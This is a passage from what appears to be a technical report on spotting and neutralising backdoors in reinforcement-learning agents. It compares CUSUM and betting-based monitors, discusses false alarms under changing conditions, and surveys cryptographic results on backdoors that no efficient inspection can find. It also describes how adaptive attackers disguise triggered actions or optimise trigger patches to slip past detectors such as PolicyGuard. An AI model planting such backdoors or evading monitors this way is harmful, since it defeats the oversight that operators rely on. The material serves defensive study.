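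Suppose clean suspicion scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, triggered scores follow the same curve shifted to mean 1, and steps are independent. At each step, CUSUM adds the score minus 0.5 to a running total, which tends to fall in clean play and rise under a trigger. If it raises an alarm when the total reaches 16, false alarms are at least 8.9 million steps apart on average, or about a day at 10 milliseconds per step. It detects a lasting trigger after about 32 steps, or a third of a second. A detector that judged each step separately, with one false alarm a day, would take an average of about 11 minutes to detect the same trigger.

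The delay is still a problem for short attacks. Five triggered steps add only about 2.5 to the total, and a triggered Breakout agent may lose a life after 20 steps. Correlated scores also weaken the guarantee, because a long, harmless run of high scores can push the total over the threshold.

### CUSUM on reinforcement-learning agents

*Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) applies CUSUM to agents without backdoors. Out-of-distribution detection means recognizing conditions that differ from those in training. The paper's detector, DEXTER, computes hundreds of statistics from the last ten observations and measures how easily random splits separate them from clean data. DEXTER+C feeds these scores into CUSUM, with a threshold meant to flag 1% of clean episodes. If one episode in 1,000 contained a trigger, that rate would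 produce about ten false alarms for every real one, even if the detector caught every trigger.

The agents learned to act with random noise in their observations. During a test episode, the noise kept its strength but became correlated from one step to the next, as it might with a faulty sensor. Other tests changed the physics. The table gives the average number of steps before an alarm; a value of about 200 means the detector almost never raised one. The comparison method applies CUSUM to the errors of a model that predicts the next observation.

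| Task and change | DEXTER+C | Prediction errors with CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole, light correlated noise | 23.2 | 138.8 |
| Balancing a pole, strong correlated noise | 14.9 | 199.1 |
| Balancing a pole, severe change in body mass | 50.9 | 2.9 |
| Reaching with an arm, light correlated noise | 60.9 | 21.3 |
| Reaching with an arm, severe change in body mass | 52.1 | 201.0 |

Neither method was reliably fast. Prediction errors revealed a severe change in the pole task within three steps but missed the same kind of change in the arm task. DEXTER+C was more consistent, but many of its delays would be too long to save a triggered agent.

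The published DEXTER+C algorithm would also raise more false alarms than intended. When setting the threshold, it lets the running total go below zero, but during deployment it resets negative totals to zero, which can only raise later totals. If the scores are independent, this increases the false-positive rate from 1% to roughly 2% of episodes.

Continuous operation would be a bigger problem. The algorithm subtracts only the average clean score, so the total does not tend to fall during clean play and reaches higher values as time passes. Under the same assumption, a run ten times as long as the calibration episodes would have about an 80% chance of a false alarm. Subtracting slightly more than the average would prevent this, but it would also slow detection.

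### Betting against normal behaviour

CUSUM eventually raises a false alarm if it runs long enough. A *conformal test martingale* can limit the chance of ever raising one. *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* (2024) gives the general construction, which works like a series of bets:

1. Compare each new suspicion score with the earlier ones. Its *p-value* is roughly the share of scores at least as high.
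2. Start with a capital of 1 and multiply it at each step by a payoff that depends on the p-value. The payoff must average 1 when all p-values are equally likely.
3. Raise an alarm when the capital reaches 1/α.

If the data are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering is equally likely, the p-values are uniform and the bets make no profit on average. Ville's inequality then limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm to α, however long the deployment lasts. *WATCH* (2025) explains that such methods also let the user stop at any time.

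One possible payoff for a p-value p is 1/(2√p). A p-value of 0.01 then multiplies the capital by 5, so three in a row raise it from 1 to 125, enough for an alarm at α = 1%. But on clean steps, the capital typically shrinks by about 18% per step. After 1,000 clean steps, it would take about 123 p-values of 0.01 in a row to raise the alarm. More cautious bets lose less, and restarting the capital at 1 removes the accumulated loss, but every restart adds another chance of a false alarm.

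Game data also violate exchangeability, since the ball's position in one frame largely determines its position in the next. Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026) avoid this assumption in *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* by betting against a model of the environment. For each state and action, the model gives a range of probabilities for what happens next. If each bet is fair, meaning its average payoff is at most 1 for every probability in the range, Ville's inequality again limits false alarms over the whole run.

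In one of their examples, an agent moves along a line, and the model puts the chance of a successful step to the right between 65% and 85%. A bet that multiplies the capital by 1.1 after a success and by 0.4 after a failure is fair, because its average payoff under the model is at most 0.995. If wind raises the true success rate to 95%, the logarithm of the capital grows by an average of g = 0.045 per step. The expected delay is about log(1/α)/g, which is 67 steps for α = 5% and 154 steps for α = 0.1%. Making false alarms 50 times rarer therefore multiplies the delay by only about 2.3.

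Kurečka and colleagues tested their monitors on simulated systems, the largest with 18 million states, and on grid worlds, using runs of 10,000 steps and a false-alarm limit (α) of 5%. In each of the 148 cases where the model was correct, the monitors raised an alarm in fewer than 5% of runs. The monitors were also compared with an ideal monitor that knew the true probabilities. Of the runs in which the ideal monitor raised an alarm, their main monitor missed 5.0%, while two earlier methods missed 15.8% and 21.5%.

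This monitor could still miss a backdoor entirely. It checks whether the environment responds normally to each action, and the environment still responds normally when a triggered agent walks into lava. The same mathematics would also work for bets on the agent's actions, but the defender would need a model of how the agent acts when no trigger is present. As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published such a test on a backdoored reinforcement-learning agent.

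### Alarms without an attack

All these guarantees assume that normal conditions stay the same. A smudge on a camera lens alters many observations in a row, much as a sticker used as a trigger would. An alarm about the smudge correctly detects a change, but it is a false alarm because the smudge isn't an attack.

Detectors can respond strongly to mild changes. In the pole task, Aljaafari and colleagues' detector, which uses just two statistics per number in the observation, reached an AUROC of 0.90 when light noise became correlated. The noise was weak enough that agents trained with it lost only about 1% of their reward. Aljaafari and colleagues don't report how much reward the agents lost when the noise became correlated, so it is unclear whether the change warranted an alarm. They also leave open whether their detector can distinguish between kinds of noise.

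In *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025) tested their detector on changes to gravity, wind, mass and other physical properties, and on random changes to the agent's actions. Its AUROC for these changes was 0.73 to 0.81 across four tasks. None of the changes involved a backdoor, so each detection would be a false alarm for someone looking only for triggers.

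The method Prashant and colleagues use to guarantee a high detection rate also causes many false alarms. To guarantee 95% detection, it sets the threshold at the 5th percentile of prediction errors from clean episodes, so 95% of clean errors also exceed it. They acknowledge that false positives are high and reduce them by requiring five models to agree. If the models' errors were independent, the detector would still flag 77% of clean transitions. The guarantee also assumes that changed conditions produce errors at least as large as clean ones, which cannot be confirmed from clean data.

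*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) shows that conformal martingales do not generally separate harmful changes from harmless ones. One of its classification tests included a change that cut accuracy by more than 10 percent, and the martingales detected it in only a small fraction of 50 runs.

A change in conditions affects many episodes at once. If one episode in 1,000 contained a trigger and winter weather raised the activation detector's false-positive rate from 3% to 30%, only about 0.3% of alarms would be real until spring. The count would exceed the 119 alarms expected from the backdoored policy, so an operator could mistake the effect of bad weather for a backdoor.

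Some methods adapt to changed data by themselves. In *Retrain or not retrain* (2021), a conformal martingale grew when the data switched to red wines, then stopped growing once it had adapted to them. This would reduce a detector's false alarms after a harmless change, but it could also make a long-lasting trigger look normal.

Recalibrating on live data has a similar weakness, so collecting new clean data under the new conditions is safer. Kurečka and colleagues' approach is an alternative when the defender can foresee the change. In the example of the agent on a line, the wind also lowers the success rate of steps to the left to 55%. Widening the model's range to 55–95% would stop the wind from raising alarms, but the monitor would also miss any tampering that stayed within that range.

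## Attackers who know the detector

Most of the tests described so far used attacks that existed before the detector did, so the attacks weren't designed to evade it. Someone selling a backdoored agent today could be an *adaptive attacker*, who reads the published defences first and designs the backdoor to get past them.

### Why older attacks make an easy test

An attacker unaware of projection may still choose a trigger that projection removes. Manoj and Blum (2021) proved in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* that when a linear classifier's clean data fill only a small subspace of a much larger space, a trigger in a random direction lies mostly outside that subspace and still works. In the mobile-network data, where the defender keeps 20 of 160 directions, a random trigger would have on average 87.5% of its squared length in the 140 directions removed. Success against such triggers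 is weak evidence that projection would stop an attacker who chooses the direction deliberately.

In Yu and colleagues' comparison, the defences BIRD and SHINE both recovered much less against a reward-constrained attack than against ordinary attacks. Both defences predate the reward-constrained attack.

Testing a defence against attacks can prove that it has a weakness, but not that it would stop attacks that weren't tried. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) warn in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that research on backdoors can become a cat-and-mouse game without formal definitions and proofs.

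### Two attempts to fool PolicyGuard

Guo and Huang tested PolicyGuard against attackers who had a copy of its model. In the humanoid race and You Shall Not Pass, the attacker chose harmful actions close enough to normal ones that their uncertainty matched that of clean play. The attacker then trained the victim to respond to an opponent's trigger with those actions.

The backdoor did not work at poisoning rates up to 40%, including the usual 20%. Above 40%, it began to work, but the victim's clean win rate dropped significantly, and its uncertainty when the trigger was present rose well above the clean level.

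The failures below 40% may have occurred because the network did not learn such a faint association, or because it did but the near-normal actions were not bad enough to make the victim lose. The second explanation would be more reassuring, because actions close enough to normal to stay hidden would then be too mild to cause harm, at least in these games. Comparing the victim's actions with and without the trigger would help distinguish the two. A hard-coded backdoor needs no learning, so it would avoid the first problem, but the paper does not test one with disguised actions.

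An attacker who runs the whole training can use a 40% poisoning rate. The drop in clean performance is a bigger obstacle, but only if the buyer knows how often a good agent should win.

In the second test, on Breakout, the attacker searched for a patch that kept the detector's uncertainty as low as possible, then trained the backdoor with that patch. PolicyGuard's AUROC was 0.837, compared with 0.869 for an ordinary patch.

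Guo and Huang suggest two reasons for this small drop. They refitted the detector before the test, so the patch may have suited only the attacker's copy. The harmful actions also soon lead to unfamiliar observations, which a patch cannot hide. Refitting is realistic because a defender calibrates the detector after receiving the agent, but an attacker could prepare for differences between fits. Scoring the same agent with the attacker's copy would show how much the refitting contributed.

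These tests cover two strategies in three simulated games, and are good evidence that simple attempts to imitate normal behaviour fail against PolicyGuard. They do not cover an attacker who checks the trained agent against the detector throughout training, or a task where one slightly wrong action does serious damage.

### Informed tests of other defences

Projection has done badly against triggers chosen to exploit its weakness, such as the missing brick and three of the four attacks on the telemetry channels the agent relies on. The activation detector was tested on an agent that learned its backdoor from altered rewards, with no reported training pressure to keep its activations normal.

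BehaviorGuard assumes that a backdoor must shift the agent's action probabilities to work reliably, but it has not been tested against attackers who keep that shift small. This is an important gap because an attacker could make the shift smaller by accepting a less reliable backdoor.

### Backdoors that no efficient inspection can find

Goldwasser and colleagues used cryptography to study whether some backdoor would escape every detector, a question that testing more attacks cannot settle. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier that approves loans. The company keeps a secret *backdoor key*, which lets it flip the decision on any application by changing the application slightly.

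The backdoor is *undetectable* if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. *Black-box undetectability* holds against inspectors who can only submit inputs and read the outputs, while *white-box undetectability* holds even against those who have the complete model, including its weights.

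Goldwasser and colleagues proved two main results:

- Every procedure for training a classifier has a version that plants a black-box undetectable backdoor, if one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of cryptography depends on them.
- A white-box undetectable backdoor exists for *random Fourier features*, a method that trains only the output layer of a network with one random hidden layer. This result assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve.

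The first construction uses a digital signature, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The backdoor responds only to inputs that contain a valid signature. An inspector who reads the code may notice the signature check, but cannot efficiently find an input that activates the backdoor. In the second construction, the company runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers.

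Deep reinforcement learning normally trains every layer, so the white-box result does not directly cover the agents in this report. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extended white-box undetectability to deep networks, but the first layer, which compresses the input into fewer numbers, must still be random and frozen. The later layers must not stretch or shrink differences between inputs too much, and the network's inputs must be whole numbers in a limited range.

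Within that class, even an inspector with unlimited computing power can barely distinguish the two kinds of model. The statistical distance between them is about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. If a network compressed Breakout's 28,224 inputs (n) to 100 numbers (m), the distance would be about 0.06, and the best possible test would identify the backdoored model about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

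Here the key instead turns any input into a distant one that produces nearly the same output. An agent could therefore fail to react to a large change in what it observes. Bogdanov and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the key can efficiently find comparably strong pairs of such inputs.

### What poisoning alone cannot hide

An attacker who can only poison the training data has less power. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors that enter a model only through the labels on poisoned examples. The attacker can plant such a backdoor only if the training procedure can learn the trigger rule from those examples, and in that case a defender with equally many labelled examples can learn the rule by running the same procedure. In experiments on four language models, every effective backdoor could be reconstructed.

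The proof also covers data computed from such labels, including preferences used to train a policy. An attack that changes only the rewards on triggered steps looks similar, but the proof assumes independent training examples. An agent's actions determine what it observes next, so the result would need a separate proof for agents.

The defender also needs examples of the trigger, and at runtime it has none before the first attack. TrojDRL's attacker poisoned 20,000 states. Collecting that many examples would take 1,000 attacks of 20 steps each, although a simple patch would probably need far fewer. Kaneko's result also excludes attackers who edit the weights or tamper with the random numbers, and the seller of a finished policy can do either.

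### Judging each input as it arrives

A runtime defender has an easier problem than an inspector, because the trigger has to appear in the input. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, describe this problem as a game. The functions in it give each input the answer 0 or 1:

1. The attacker, who knows the detection strategy, chooses a distribution of inputs D and a clean function f from a class F.
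2. Chance selects a trigger x* from D.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must give a different answer from f on x*, but may differ from f on at most a share ε of inputs drawn from D.
4. With equal probability, the defender receives either f and a random input or f* and x*, and has to decide which. The defender sees the whole function and can draw more inputs from D.

The class F is *ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ* if some detection strategy wins with at least that probability against every attacker.

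The random trigger is essential. Suppose F contains the functions that return 1 on exactly one input. An attacker who knew the trigger before choosing f could make f return 1 on the trigger and f* return 1 on some other random input. Whether given f or f*, the defender would see an ordinary member of F and a random input, and could only guess whether the function had a backdoor.

#### When detection is possible

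The answer depends on the *VC dimension* of F, the largest number of inputs on which functions in F can produce every possible pattern of answers. For a defender with unlimited computing power, the best possible confidence is 1 − Θ(vε), or 1/2 if that is larger, where v is the VC dimension and Θ means "up to a constant factor". Detection therefore becomes nearly certain only when ε is much smaller than 1/v.

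The winning strategy takes a small random sample of inputs, labels them with the suspect function, learns a replacement function from them, and uses it to predict the answer on the input being checked. It repeats this with fresh samples and rejects the input if most predictions disagree with the suspect function. Each sample contains about 1/(5ε) inputs, so it has at least an 80% chance of missing every input that the attacker changed.

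Christiano and colleagues prove that the error is at most about 15vε. With v = 1,000 and ε = one in a million, this bound is 1.5%. With v = 1 million, which is plausible for a small Atari network, ε would have to be below about one in 30 million for the bound to fall below the 50% error rate of random guessing.

The best general strategy takes exponential time, so Christiano and colleagues also studied efficient defenders against attackers whose ε is below a suitable polynomial limit. If an efficient algorithm can learn every function in a class from random examples, an efficient defender can protect that class. An efficient defender can also protect some classes that no efficient algorithm can learn, at least in a model where programs can consult a shared random function.

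But if one-way functions and *indistinguishability obfuscation* exist, no efficient strategy can protect the class of all polynomial-size circuits. Indistinguishability obfuscation scrambles programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart two scrambled programs with the same behaviour. No efficient defender can then tell the attacker's two cases apart, even though it can see the trigger.

#### Looking inside the computation

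Decision trees allow a much faster defence. A tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. If inputs are uniformly random, about one in a million reaches a particular leaf 20 tests deep, so in a tree with 1,000 leaves, at most about 0.1% of inputs get that deep. A backdoor that affects very few inputs usually needs a deep leaf, so the defender can run the tree once on each input and flag those that reach one.

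Vyas and colleagues' activation detector relies on a similar idea, since it looks for neurons outside their usual range. Christiano and colleagues give an example, found by Thomas Read, in which checking each part separately fails. Two logical formulas with n binary inputs disagree on only one of the 2ⁿ possible input combinations. Yet every gate in the backdoored formula receives each possible pattern of its own inputs at least one time in eight. With n = 50, the trigger is one combination in about 10¹⁵, but no gate receives anything unusual when it appears.

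Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form exposes a part that is almost never active on random inputs. The example is artificial, and nobody knows whether training could produce a neural network like it. Still, the example proves that a rare trigger doesn't have to cause rare activity in any single component.

### From classifiers to agents

An agent's harmful actions can still be visible even if its backdoor is undetectable. In Breakout, for example, anyone watching can see a triggered agent's paddle stop moving. The cryptographic proofs concern what an inspector can learn from the model without the key, and an operator watching a triggered agent has more information than that inspector.

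A detector that relies on the agent's behaviour may respond too late, because it needs at least one abnormal action to detect. In the toy problem from Bharti and colleagues, one wrong move loses the entire long-run return. BehaviorGuard waits for five drifting steps, which can be soon enough in games where failure takes longer, but not when the first harmful action is irreversible. An override has to judge the proposed action before the agent carries it out.

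The positive results on runtime detection also apply only partly to real attacks. In the game, the trigger is drawn at random from ordinary inputs, whereas a real attacker chooses it. TrojDRL's patch never appears in clean play, so it would not be in D. The impossibility result carries over better, because it holds even though the attacker in the game cannot choose the trigger.

An agent also makes many decisions in a row, so a strategy that wins the game 99% of the time could still flag 2% of clean inputs, which is four steps in a clean 200-step episode. When a trigger consists of several observations, the defender has to treat the whole history as one input, which makes learning harder.

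A defender could still experiment with the voting strategy by training many small copies of a policy on different samples of its clean behaviour, then comparing their votes with the original policy's proposed action. The copies would probably not reproduce a backdoor that was never active in their training data. But they might disagree often in clean play, because several Breakout actions can be equally good.

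### Neutralizing a backdoor without finding it

To counter undetectable backdoors, Goldwasser and colleagues looked for defences that do not rely on detection. One is *randomized smoothing*, which adds random noise to many copies of an input and combines the model's answers. A small trigger then has little effect, however the attacker built the model.

The MIT lecture *Backdoors in ML* (Vafa, 2026) gives the exact guarantee for a classifier that takes a majority vote. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning answer has probability p, no change shorter than σΦ⁻¹(p) can alter the result. Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. For p = 0.9 it is about 1.28, so noise with σ = 0.5 protects against changes shorter than about 0.64.

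That is too little for Breakout. If pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1, turning a 3×3 patch from black to white is a change of length 3. With p = 0.9, the noise would need a standard deviation of 2.3, more than twice the difference between black and white. Noise that strong would probably hide the ball. An attacker who knows the noise level can also choose a larger trigger.

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) obtained a stronger guarantee by using structure in the correct answers. Vafa explains the idea with a calculator that occasionally makes mistakes. To compute 595 + 1,431 safely, the user picks a random number r, computes (595 + r) + (1,431 − r), and repeats this with other values of r. The most common result is almost certainly right, even if the calculator always fails on the original sum.

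The same approach works when the correct answers lie on a line. Suppose they follow 3x + 2, but a backdoored model outputs 0 instead of 14 at x = 4. The defender queries the model at x = 9 and x = 14, receives 29 and 44, and extends the line through those points back to x = 4, which gives 14. Because the defender chooses the queries at random, the attacker cannot make the model wrong on them without making it inaccurate overall.

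Vafa calls a defence secure if its output on every input is statistically close to that of a procedure that doesn't use the model. The attacker's choices then have almost no influence on the result. The defence must also be accurate and use far fewer resources than learning the task again. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues proved that secure defences exist when the correct answers are close to a linear function or a polynomial. These defences need only black-box access to the model.

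No known formula of this kind gives the best action in Breakout, but the game is symmetrical, so mirroring the screen should swap left and right. A defender could run the policy on both the original and mirrored screens and compare the actions, which might expose a patch that works only in the top left corner. However, the policy may play badly on mirrored screens even without a backdoor, and an attacker who expected the check could use a symmetrical trigger. Vafa lists as open questions what structure such defences need and how well they perform in practice.
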